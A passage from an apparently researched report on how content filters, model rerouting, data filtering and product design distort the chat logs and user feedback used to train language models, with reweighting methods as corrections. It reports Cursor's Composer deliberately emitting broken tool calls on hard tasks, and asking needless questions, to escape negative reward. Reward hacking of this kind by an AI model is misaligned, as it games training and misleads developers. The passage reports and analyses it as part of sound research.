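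Of the 720 harmful prompts, 22 got past the filter, and the model answered 17 of them, or 77%. That is close to the 73% it answered without a filter, so a developer who knew which prompts had reached the model could still see that it was unsafe. But 19 of the 22 came from XSTest, which supplied 200 of the original 720, so almost no blunt requests remained in the evidence.

The added refusals can be wrongly attributed to the model. The filter made 24 of the 27 refusals of safe questions. The other 3 were counted as the model's, but one was a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties that the phrase detector misread as a refusal. Training code that counted all 27 as the model's would make the model look about nine times as over-cautious as it was.

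Some systems record enough to distinguish a filter's intervention from the model's own refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three cases. When a classifier intervenes, the response's stop reason field is set to "refusal". Failed input checks return an error code, and a refusal that the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text. A developer who saves only the text of conversations loses this distinction.

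A refusal can disappear from the conversation history. Anthropic tells app developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered a classifier, or to clear the history, because further requests will otherwise keep failing. If they do, a dataset built from the later requests will contain conversation histories that differ from what users saw.

### Filters on the draft

An output filter leaves the developer with a full draft to keep or throw away.

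*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared filters in different positions on the same conversations. Annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, at several levels of severity. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one without a filter, and annotators labelled the prompts and replies. The researchers then worked out what users would have seen with Microsoft's production filter on the prompt, on the reply, or on both. They counted a turn as useful if the user would have seen a harmless and relevant reply.

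| Position of the filter | Useful turns | Harmful replies shown | Blocked turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Prompt | 47.8% | 1.3% | 49.8% |
| Reply | 85.7% | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| Prompt and reply | 45.8% | 1.0% | 52.1% |
| Reply, with rewriting | 95.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

The prompt filter blocked 622 turns. The model would have given a harmless reply in 592 of them, often to a harmful request, and a harmful reply in only 30. A log from a product with this filter would omit nearly half of the model's replies on sensitive subjects.

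The reply filter blocked far less, but of the 120 replies it blocked, only 16 were harmful. The other 104 were harmless and relevant, and at least 78 of them answered prompts that annotators had judged harmful. A developer who wants to teach the next model how to handle a dangerous request would want these examples, but a log of displayed replies doesn't include them. The filter also let through 30 of the 46 harmful replies, so it was much weaker than the one in the invented example.

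Hu, Park and colleagues loaded this test with harmful prompts, and they warn against reading the percentages as production rates. They also replayed 150,454 real inputs from two days of traffic. With filters on both prompt and reply, about 0.15% of turns, or around 224, ended in a block, while only about 118 harmful replies got through. Leaving out the blocked turns therefore removes a large share of the log's evidence about safety, even though they are a tiny share of the log. An automatic grader labeled the harmful content in this replay because privacy rules barred anyone from reading the conversations.

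The last row of the table covers a setup that rewrites flagged replies instead of blocking them. A small model, Qwen3-4B, writes the new version, and the filter checks it. Users get far more useful answers, but the log becomes harder to interpret because 117 of its replies come from a different model. The researchers reviewed 109 rewrites and found that 72 were refusals, which averaged 61 words, compared with 326 for the originals. In some cases related to self-harm, the rewrite left out a crisis hotline that the original reply had included. If the log gives only the main model's name, a reviewer would conclude that the main model tends to leave out crisis hotlines.

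Plain blocking causes similar confusion. When the nurse insisted that she needed the dose, she was objecting to the filter's stock message. If the training code labels that message as the assistant's, her reply looks like a complaint about the model's caution. The rewriting method of Jin, Xu and colleagues would turn the stock message into a better answer and train the model to prefer it, although the model had already tried to give the dose. Enough examples like this could teach a model to give in when users push back on a refusal. Code that trains the model to imitate logged replies would instead teach it to refuse whenever the filter does.

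### Rerouting to another model

Some products send a risky request to another model instead of blocking it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how this works for developers using its models. When a safety classifier declines a request to Claude Fable 5, for example, the service can run the same request on Claude Opus 4.8. The user gets an answer, so the log contains a normal exchange and the user's real reaction, but that reaction is to the fallback model's reply.

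The response names the model that answered, and a marker called a fallback block records both models and the reason for the switch. With this information, training code can credit the reply correctly. Some cases still need care:

- If the classifier steps in halfway through a streamed reply, the second model continues from the first one's text. A thumbs-down then applies to a reply with two authors. The event that opens the stream names only the original model.
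- If the app isn't streaming, the response leaves out the unfinished text, and only its token count remains.
- For about an hour after a switch, later requests in that conversation can go straight to the second model. These turns have no fallback block, because no model declined them. A developer has to find them in a separate list of attempts.

Rerouting also makes comparisons between models unfair, because the tension of the conversation is a confounder. Suppose two models are equally good, and both would satisfy 80% of users in ordinary conversations and 50% in tense ones. Out of 1,000 conversations, the classifier sends the 50 tense ones to the second model. The first model then has a satisfaction rate of 80% in the log and the second has 50%, though each would have scored 78.5% on all 1,000 conversations.

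### Filters on stored data

A filter on the training data acts after the user has seen the reply and reacted to it. The developer can keep the original log, but the model isn't trained on the discarded examples. Leaving them out can do harm, as it did at the coding-tool company Cursor, where a model learned to fail on purpose as a result.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. Software in the editor turns users' actions into reward signals. Each round of training starts with billions of tokens from conversations with the current version of the model. Cursor uses the rewards to compute new weights, checks the new version for regressions with its own tests, and releases it. A round takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions a day. Because rounds are this short,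 nearly all the data comes from the version Cursor is training, which makes over-optimisation less likely.

In a live test, Cursor found that the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often than Composer 1.5's. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no baseline rates or margins of error, so the significance of the first two changes is hard to judge.

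Composer works by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, which can't run. Composer then learned to emit invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward.

An example shows why this happened on hard tasks in particular. Suppose a success gets a reward of +1 and a failure −1 (Cursor hasn't published its real values). If Composer succeeds at a task 20% of the time, an honest attempt averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call gets neither reward nor penalty because the example is discarded. Training therefore makes the honest attempt less likely, and since the probabilities of all outputs add up to one, the broken call becomes more likely. On a task with a 90% success rate, an honest attempt averages +0.8 and stays the better choice.

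Meanwhile, the training data would appear to improve. Suppose Composer succeeds on 20% of hard tasks and 90% of easy ones, and is given 100 of each. If it attempts them all, it completes 110 of 200, or 55%. If it breaks its call on 90 of the hard tasks, it completes only 92, but the data contains only the other 110 attempts, so the recorded success rate rises to 84%.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. A broken call then scores −1 in the calculation, worse than the −0.6 for trying.

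Composer's code editing had a related fault. Its reward depended partly on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. The rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, asked fewer questions after training on heart reactions, so we can't infer much from either result about how many questions users want.

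Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, because real users won't put up with them and each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for the clarifying questions, which showed up in the edit rate. It is less convincing for the broken calls, because a user's annoyance at one has no effect on training if the pipeline deletes that example.

### Blocked drafts as training labels

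Filters can also add information to a log. Each decision is a judgement about a piece of text, so a developer who saves the draft, the filter's score and the decision has a labelled example that an unfiltered product would not produce. With the figures at the start of this section, the developer would have 1,900 labelled failures in place of 100 unlabelled ones.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari saved an unfiltered reply to all 970 of their prompts, along with Jev's score for every prompt and for each of the 774 replies that weren't refusals. This let them work out what any combination of thresholds would have done without running the models again. In one design, Jev blocked the riskiest prompts, passed the safest, and checked the reply for those in between. When they recalculated the results without the reply check, they found that it had prevented 7 answers to harmful prompts and blocked 6 answers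 to safe ones. Saved scores also make it possible to compare replies just above and just below a filter's threshold.

The reconstruction worked because each test was a single message with no real user. In a live conversation, the user would have responded differently to a different reply, and a saved draft can't show what they would have written.

The filter's mistakes also become mistakes in the labels. A researcher who read the 13 replies that Jev blocked in that design found that 6 were safe. Microsoft's filter did worse on the prompts of Hu, Park and colleagues, where 104 of the 120 replies it blocked were harmless. A reward model trained on raw filter decisions would learn to penalise careful answers on sensitive topics and to treat everything the filter missed as safe. Where privacy rules allow it, having people review a sample of both blocked and unblocked drafts would reduce these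 errors.

Microsoft's documentation page *Content filtering* also describes an "annotate only" setting, which returns the filter's labels without blocking anything. This preserves the user's reaction as well as the label, but it exposes people to whatever the filter would have stopped. Customers need Microsoft's approval to use it.

### Training a model to suit its filter

A more ambitious approach uses the filter's score in training, so that the model and filter work better together. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that the obvious method, rewarding the model for avoiding blocks, pushes it towards replies that only just pass, where the filter makes most of its mistakes. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards the model for staying away from the filter's threshold on either side and leaves the filter unchanged.

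The argument starts from a filter that gives each draft a score t, with higher scores meaning more likely to be unsafe, and blocks anything at or above a threshold. As t rises, showing the draft becomes less valuable and blocking it becomes more valuable. A well-chosen threshold is the point where the two are worth the same. Below it the system shows the draft, which is worth at least as much as at the threshold, and above it the system blocks the draft, which is also worth at least as much. The threshold is therefore where the system does worst. With a threshold of 0.5, the reward for reply y to prompt x is

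R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|,

where u is the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. A draft with t = 0.5 gets no bonus, and a draft with t = 0.02 gets 0.48. So does a draft with t = 0.98, because a flagrantly harmful draft is easy to block.

Ball and Haupt trained four open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 7,880 prompts. The prompts included ordinary instructions, harmful questions and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its safety rules. Llama Guard 2 was the filter, and GPT-4.1 judged what users would see after filtering. Average harmfulness fell for every model, for instance from 0.19 to 0.04 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and from 0.14 to 0.03 for the 14-billion one. Helpfulness rose significantly for two of the models and didn't change significantly for the other two.

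The variations Ball and Haupt tried were less encouraging. Without the helpfulness score, the smallest model ended up refusing almost everything, although the larger ones did well. Weaker filters also made results worse. With ShieldGemma-2B, for example, the helpfulness of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 2.99 to 2.10. In another variation, they rewarded unsafe drafts whenever the prompt looked unsafe, expecting the filter to catch them. Harmfulness rose for three of the four models because the filter missed some of those drafts.

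Boundary Guidance improves the product, but it can make the log less informative about the model. A reply to a jailbreak can earn the bonus by becoming either clearly safe or clearly unsafe, and after filtering, both changes reduce the harmfulness that users see. The scores for the filtered system don't distinguish between them. A developer who kept only the displayed replies couldn't tell whether the model had become safer or just easier to block.

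Ball and Haupt also acknowledge that the method may fail where the filter is confidently wrong, since the model could then produce more of the harm the filter misses. The 82 euphemistic replies in the opening example may be such a case. If the filter scores them 0.05, they receive nearly the full bonus, and the log records them as ordinary replies. Ball and Haupt leave open what happens when a developer trains a model against one filter and deploys it behind another.

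## How does product design affect who gives feedback and what it means?

Product design affects whose conversations reach the training data, which of those users react, and what their reactions measure. These effects remain even in conversations unaffected by caps or filters, so a thumbs-up rarely shows what a typical user thinks of a reply's quality.

### Who appears in the data

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. By default, it doesn't train on data from its business products or API. It also doesn't train on Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes similar rules for commercial products, and Anthropic's consumer page of the same name excludes incognito chats even if the user has agreed to training.

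If the nurse used her hospital's business account, her conversation would normally be missing from the training data. If she asked the same question at home on a personal account, it could be included. The data may therefore leave out much of the professional work that people do with the models.

Rating a response can make a conversation available for training when it would otherwise be excluded. If someone who has opted out clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Anthropic may do the same with a rated chat from a commercial account, though an organisation's owner can disable the rating button. For these users, a conversation enters the data only if they rate something in it. Suppose they have 100,000 conversations, of which 10% go badly, and they rate 5% of the bad ones and 0.5% of the good ones. The developer receives 500 bad conversations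 and 450 good ones, so the failure rate appears to be 53%.

Anthropic removes user and customer IDs from rated chats before using them, and doesn't combine rated chats with the user's other chats. This protects privacy, but it also prevents an analyst from telling whether fifty complaints came from fifty people or one.

Public datasets have selection effects too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat's users shared their conversations in return for free access to GPT models, while LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people test and compare models. The LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations are shorter and contain more odd or badly defined tasks.

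### Who reacts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DRIFT* that 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and that these users often have extreme opinions. Any correction for who gives feedback has to allow for the possibility that users' opinions affect whether they give it, as *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) does.

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot gets something wrong. Most of the five inexperienced users hadn't known they could give feedback. The experienced ones often repeated the request, started a new chat or switched to another model. One stopped giving feedback if the model got basic things wrong more than twice, so some of the worst conversations may contain little criticism.

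The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, an interface to GPT-4o that lets users comment on highlighted passages, compare versions and get help with wording a criticism. Twenty people did one writing task in it and another in ChatGPT. In FeedbackGPT, 91% of feedback messages were specific enough to act on, compared with 66% in ChatGPT, and the average message was more than twice as long. Yet the models' failures were about equally common in both, and participants were about equally satisfied with the results. A developer who judged the two products by the amount of criticism in their logs could wrongly conclude that FeedbackGPT had the worse model.

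The participants came from technology companies and universities and had to spend at least 20 minutes on each task. Some found the extra commenting tiring. Ordinary users might not bother to comment, so we can't infer from the experiment how much feedback such an interface would collect in a real product.

Mood matters as well. Meta's users tended to send hearts as they said goodbye, which made farewells look like good replies.

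### What a reaction measures

Praise can measure how agreeable a model is. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised replies were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. In LMSYS, many of these prompts came from users trying to jailbreak the model, who praised it for complying. A reward model trained on that praise would learn to favour compliance with harmful requests.

Speed can affect reactions too. In Cursor's live test, users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, but they also waited less, so some of the improvement may have come from a faster tool rather than better edits.

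Whether users complain also depends on how much work it takes. Several of Sharma and colleagues' participants accepted a mediocre reply and repaired it themselves because that was quicker than more prompting. Suppose a mistake takes two minutes to fix by hand and five to explain. Many users will fix it without complaining, and the reply will look successful. If a new interface cuts the explanation to one minute, complaints will rise even though the model makes the same mistakes.

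Some follow-up messages express a personal wish. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. They used a model to classify whether each critical message in a set of real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone. A human reviewer checked 165 of these classifications and marked 86.1% as correct.

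### Training on what users complain about

Liu and colleagues tested whether such messages make useful training data. They first labelled every user message after the opening one in 109 conversations as praise, negative feedback or no feedback. They divided negative feedback into four types: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, and asking for missing information.

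Feedback made up more than half of the messages in later turns, and little of it was praise. In the 34 WildChat conversations, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards counted as feedback. The definition is broad enough that a request to label a graph's axis counts as negative feedback. The LMSYS conversations also came from an earlier study that had found feedback in them, so they can't show how common feedback is. Refusals don't seem to explain the negative feedback, since they made up less than 3% of replies and were no more common before it.

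The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in more conversations. When they tested it against their own labels, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. These errors carried over into the training data.

For each dataset, they collected 20,000 conversations in which the user had apparently complained. GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies in two ways, either from the original request alone or with the old reply and the complaint as well. They then trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new replies. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions written by people, and on 500 longer, harder requests from WildBench, which come from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat (higher is better):

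| Training replies | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random conversations, request only | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Complaints, request only | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Complaints, using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training, using the complaint gave both models their best MT-Bench score and their worst WildBench score, with Vicuna falling below its original WildBench score. With LMSYS data, using the complaint again lowered both models' WildBench scores compared with the request-only replies, but it improved only Vicuna's MT-Bench score.

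Liu and colleagues suggest that targeted data may help only with easier tasks, or that it may teach a model to look for unspoken wishes even when requests are already clear, as they are in WildBench. The second explanation fits their data, in which each example paired the original request with a reply that met a later demand. A model trained to answer "give me a pasta recipe" with a vegan dish learns to add conditions the user never mentioned. This might help with a short, vague question but would hurt with a detailed one.

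Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is useful and that AI judges fail to notice the improvement. They inserted errors into answers to 500 difficult prompts, for instance by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only inactive users. They had models revise the answers with and without feedback about the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it.

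A stronger model then compared the two revisions, seeing only the original request. It chose Gemini's revision made without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one made with feedback 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. In real conversations where only the revision with feedback had resolved the user's complaint, the stronger model chose that revision in 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. This second result is less certain because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether a real complaint had been resolved.

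This blind spot in judges may explain another of Liu and colleagues' results. On LMSYS, a reward model given only the request rated the new reply based on the complaint higher than the other new reply 19% of the time. When the model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%. The blind spot is a less convincing explanation for the WildBench scores, because the trained models were answering new requests and no complaint was hidden from the judge.

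### Learning from dissatisfaction

DRIFT also trains on complaints, but it gets better results on WildBench. Wang and colleagues used WildFeedback, a set of 88,920 conversations from WildChat. They built their method around dissatisfaction because GPT-4 labelled 12.0% of the conversations as containing dissatisfaction and only 5.0% as containing satisfaction. GPT-4 had learned its criteria from conversations with thumbs ratings, so its labels for users who never rate conversations still depend on the few who do.

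DRIFT uses the reply a user disliked as the rejected half of a preference pair. The model in training writes the preferred half from the conversation, the complaint and an instruction to improve. DRIFT trains the model on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), has the updated model write new preferred replies, and repeats. The best WildBench scores rose from 48.7 to 51.7 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.1 to 58.4 for the 14-billion-parameter model, or about 6% each. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the smaller model's win rate rose by 9 points, but by only 3 after a correction for answer length.

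A rival method called SPIN, which used replies that satisfied users as the preferred examples, lowered the smaller model's WildBench score to 37.9 after two rounds. This doesn't prove that complaints are more useful than praise for training, because the praised replies came from old ChatGPT models, and imitating them might make a newer model worse even if users liked them. DRIFT's gains may also come only from moving away from those models' replies. Using random ChatGPT replies as the rejected examples would help to test this, but neither rival method in the main comparison did so.

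Like the other methods that train on follow-up messages, DRIFT learns nothing from dissatisfied users who leave without complaining.

### How "Happy Monday" got into a model's answers

A model can learn habits unrelated to answer quality because of confounders. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, demonstrated this with a question-and-answer site for academics, where answers posted on Mondays scored higher than those posted on Fridays. Question scores showed a similar pattern and rose and fell with the number of views, so heavier traffic was a more likely cause than better writing.

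Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a small, 360-million-parameter model in two stages. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, taught it to imitate answers from the site. The second, DPO, trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 11,886 pairs of answers to the same question. On 3,000 new questions, the word "Happy" appeared in 13.7% of outputs after the first stage, close to the 14.3% expected if answers were spread evenly across the week. After DPO, it appeared in 21.2%. "Monday" rose less, from 9.1% to 11.8%.

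The bias in the data was small. In pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer won 958 times and lost 887 times. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. The experiment also lacked a control that attached the phrase to random answers, so some of the increase may come from DPO exaggerating a common opening rather than from Monday's extra votes. The model still learned to use a phrase that had no effect on the original votes.

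In another experiment, Loghmani used headline tests from the news site Upworthy, which randomly showed readers different headlines for the same story. A model trained on the comparisons scored 0.82 at picking the better headline, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on one headline from each test and its click rate, as in an ordinary log, scored 0.74, though it also had much less data.

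The second model did best on the headline tests when regularisation, a penalty that discourages complex patterns, was much stronger than the level suggested by its accuracy on held-out logs. With the stronger penalty, its predictions followed monthly swings in clicks less closely. Held-out logs have the same confounders as the training logs, so a reward model can do well on them while still relying on those confounders.

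### Subtracting a confounder

Loghmani's proposed correction, DeconfoundLM, estimates how much a confounder adds to each score and subtracts it before training the reward model. Suppose Monday traffic adds two points to an answer. A Monday answer with seven points then counts as five and loses to a Friday answer with six. In general, the method assumes that

score = g(text, other features) + h(confounders) + noise,

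estimates h, and trains on what remains.

Loghmani tested it on simulated scores for sports headlines. A headline's true quality was its sentiment s (how positive it sounded), and its observed score was s + 0.1p + noise, where p was the team's popularity. In the harder case, p itself included −10.5s, as if bad news made a team more popular. The total effect of sentiment on the score was then s − 1.05s = −0.05s, so positive headlines scored slightly lower on average even though they were better.

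A model trained on these scores wrote headlines with an average sentiment of 0.49, barely above the 0.48 before this training. Giving the reward model the popularity figure as an extra input raised the average to at most 0.52. DeconfoundLM reached 0.85, close to the 0.88 of a model trained on true sentiment with noise. It estimated the effect of popularity with an instrumental variable, which affects the score only by changing popularity.

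A real log may not contain such a variable. The method also needs the developer to have recorded the confounder, which is easy for the day of the week but usually not for a user's mood or profession. Finally, it assumes that the confounder's effect adds to the effect of the text, which would be false if Monday's readers liked different answers rather than just voting more.

### When the same people ask and judge

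Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out assumptions under which recorded choices can predict what people would choose in general. Let L(x; y, y′) be 1 if a person would prefer reply y to reply y′ for prompt x, and 0 otherwise. The assumptions are:

- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one the person would make when given that prompt and those replies.
- **Unconfoundedness:** people's preferences are unrelated to which prompts and replies they receive.
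- **Positivity:** every combination of prompt and replies has some chance of appearing.

Together, these give

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The left side is the average choice if everyone had judged the same two replies, and the right side is the average among the people who judged them. For language, positivity has to hold for features such as truthfulness rather than for whole texts, and those features must capture everything about the text that affects people's choices.

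Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of rare feature combinations by training reward models on data in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to different degrees. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 67.6% on new examples like the training data, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on examples where the two features conflicted. A developer who tested only on the first kind of example would have missed most of the decline.

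Unconfoundedness fails when people write their own prompts, because what they want affects both what they ask and how they judge the answer. To show this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a dataset in which some prompts were meant to test helpfulness and others harmlessness. An extended version had labels for both goals on every pair of replies, so they could vary how often a simulated user's goal matched the type of prompt.

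When goal and prompt type always matched, three reward models predicted choices in familiar combinations with 64% to 68% accuracy. In the opposite combinations, such as a user who wants helpfulness judging replies to a harmful prompt, all three models scored below 55%, where guessing would give 50%. When goal and prompt type were unrelated, accuracy on these opposite combinations was 60% to 64%.

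One model had an extra training objective that discouraged it from inferring the user's goal from the prompt. When goal and prompt matched 90% of the time, it scored 58.9% on the opposite combinations, compared with 55.9% for the simplest model. When they always matched, it did no better than the others. Every model was given each simulated user's goal, which real logs rarely record.

### Memory, system prompts and defaults

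A log can also omit part of what the model saw. Suppose an assistant remembers from earlier chats that the nurse works on a kidney ward, so it gives her the dose immediately, and she taps the thumbs-up. Her profession is a confounder, because it affected the reply through the assistant's memory and also made her want an exact figure. If the training example leaves out the memory, a reward model learns to favor giving the number immediately to anyone who asks, including people for whom that would be dangerous.

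Anthropic stores custom styles, conversation preferences and model settings with a rated chat. It doesn't store raw content from connectors, such as a file that Claude read from Google Drive, unless the user copied it into the chat. Anthropic can therefore receive a thumbs-down on a summary without the document needed to check it. OpenAI's Temporary Chats don't use memory, but OpenAI excludes them from training, so they can't serve as a comparison group in the training data.

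Omitting the system prompt during training causes a similar error. If the product tells the model to keep answers short, a user may give a thumbs-down because the reply left out a step. Training without that instruction will penalise the model for following it.

Default settings are harder to correct for because they often change for everyone at once. Suppose a product switches its default style from paragraphs to bullet points and, on the same day, makes the thumbs-up button more visible. The share of replies with a thumbs-up rises from 1% to 2%. A reward model trained on data from before and after will score bullet points too highly, because the data mixes their effect with the button's. Subtracting each period's average wouldn't solve this, because it would also remove any real benefit of the bullet points. To separate the two effects, the developer needs some replies in the old style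 shown with the new button. Letting users switch back would provide some, but those who switch may have different tastes from everyone else, just as users who choose their own model may.

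## What can reweighting the logs correct?

Reweighting can correct for replies and opinions that are underrepresented in a log, provided the developer knows how likely each one was to be logged. As with censoring weights, each recorded case also stands in for similar cases that are missing. Reweighting can't recover replies or opinions that had no chance of being logged.

### Inverse propensity scoring

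Users who send the nurse's first message see the dose 6% of the time, a general caution 40% and the filter's stock message 54%. Suppose the developer wants to know how satisfied they would be without the filter, when they would see the dose 60% of the time and the caution 40%. Let μ(y|x) be the propensity of reply y to prompt x under the logging policy, π(y|x) its probability under the new system, and r the user's reaction. For one prompt, the new system's average reaction is

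V(π) = Σ π(y|x) × r(x, y)

= Σ μ(y|x) × [π(y|x) / μ(y|x)] × r(x, y)

≈ (1/n) Σ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = π(yᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(yᵢ|xᵢ).

The first line sums over all possible replies. The second multiplies and divides by the propensity, which turns the sum into an average over replies from the logging policy. The third estimates that average from the n replies in the log, a method called inverse propensity scoring (IPS).

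Suppose the dose satisfies 90% of the users who see it, the caution 30% and the stock message 10%. Out of 1,000 logged exchanges, 60 contain the dose (54 satisfied users), 400 the caution (120) and 540 the stock message (54). Overall, 22.8% of users are satisfied. The weights are 0.60/0.06 = 10 for the dose, 1 for the caution and 0 for the stock message. IPS gives (54 × 10 + 120 × 1) / 1,000 = 66%, the correct rate.

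An analyst who used the model's own 60% as the propensity of the dose would give it a weight of 1 and get 17.4%. The analyst could catch this mistake by checking whether the weights average about 1, as correct weights should. Over these 1,000 exchanges, the correct weights add up to 1,000 and the wrong ones add up to 460.

Large weights also reduce precision. The 60 dose replies account for over 80% of the estimate, and by a standard formula, (Σw)² / Σw², the 1,000 exchanges give only about as much precision as 156 unweighted ones.

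The self-normalised version divides by the total weight instead of by n:

V = Σ wᵢ rᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed reactions and usually makes it less variable, but adds a small bias that shrinks as the log grows. The propensities must still be correct, at least up to a constant factor. With the analyst's mistaken weights, the estimate is 38%.

The doubly robust estimator adds a reward model, whose predicted reaction is q(x, y):

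V = (1/n) Σ [ Σ π(y|xᵢ) q(xᵢ, y) + wᵢ (rᵢ − q(xᵢ, yᵢ)) ].

The inner sum is the reward model's prediction for the new system, and the last term corrects it using the model's errors on logged replies. Suppose the reward model predicts 50% satisfaction for the dose and 30% for the caution, or 42% overall. Actual satisfaction with the dose is 40 points higher than predicted, on 60 replies with a weight of 10 each, so the correction adds 24 points and the estimate is again 66%. If the predictions are right but the weights are wrong, the errors still average out to zero, so the correction doesn't bias the estimate. It is therefore enough for either the reward model or the propensities to be right.

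All three calculations treat the dose replies that passed the filter as a fair sample of all the dose drafts, which they would be if the filter blocked nine in ten at random. But a real filter blocks drafts based on their wording, so the replies that pass may be the vaguest ones, and the blocked wordings may have had no chance of appearing.

### When the propensity depends on an unseen opinion

Weights can also correct for differences in who gives feedback. Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 replies and 8,000 of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users click a rating button 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 8%, so the log contains 80 thumbs up and 160 thumbs down, which makes satisfaction look like 33%. Dividing each count by its click rate gives 80/0.01 = 8,000 satisfied users and 160/0.08 = 2,000 dissatisfied ones, which restores the true 80%.

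The difficulty is knowing the two click rates. To measure them, the developer would need to know how many silent users were satisfied, which is the very thing the log leaves out. Each row of this table would produce the same 80 thumbs up and 160 thumbs down:

| Satisfied users | Their click rate | Dissatisfied users | Their click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.0% | 2,000 | 8.0% |
| 5,000 | 1.6% | 5,000 | 3.2% |
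| 3,333 | 2.4% | 6,667 | 2.4% |

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* describes the problem as two equations with three unknowns and tests several ways to work around it. Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco took 20,000 AI replies with quality scores from GPT-4, grouped them by topic, and dropped the roughly half that fitted no topic. They then simulated clicks, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. The true share of good replies was 62.5%, but the estimate from raw clicks was 26.2%. Weighting each topic by its own response rate raised the estimate only to 37.9%, because dissatisfied users still clicked more within each topic.

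The method that worked best started with rough guesses of the click rates, about 7% for satisfied users and two and a half times that for dissatisfied ones. It estimated 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. In 50 repeats with different simulated clicks, the interval always contained the true value. Without those guesses, a model's interval never contained it, even though the model fitted the observed clicks about as well. A good fit to the log is therefore no evidence that a correction has worked.

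The test favored the method because the simulator's baseline click rates also averaged 7%. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that a developer can set the guesses from a dashboard by initially assuming that about half of all users are satisfied. In the example above, that assumption gives click rates of 1.6% and 3.2%, and weighting by those rates returns the assumed 50%. Morandi and Viswanathan's wide intervals reduce the problem, but information about silent users has to come from another source, such as a survey of a random sample.

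Even the direction of the bias can vary. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) covers 8,880 customer-service chats, of which customers rated 537, or about 6%. A language model estimated satisfaction from every transcript, and its average was 2.91, compared with 3.62 among the surveyed customers. The model's estimates correlated at about 0.65 with customers' own ratings, so they are only a rough guide. But if the gap is real, happier customers were more likely to answer, and a correction that assumed unhappy customers answer more often would have made the estimate of average satisfaction worse.

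### Bounds without assumptions

A developer who doesn't want to guess can calculate the worst and best cases. In the example, 9,760 users didn't click. Satisfaction would be 0.8% if all of them were dissatisfied and 98.4% if all were satisfied.

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) derives the general form of this classic result. For ratings from 1 to M, the range's width is (M − 1) times the share of missing ratings, and no method can narrow it without further information or assumptions. On a five-star scale with 2.4% of users responding, the width is 3.9 stars out of a possible 4.

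The same bounds can be useful for a filter that blocks few turns. In Hu, Park and colleagues' replay of Microsoft traffic, about 0.15% of turns ended in a block, so those turns could change average satisfaction with the product by only about 0.15 percentage points. The bounds would be much wider for questions about self-harm or weapons, where the filter blocks a far larger share of turns.

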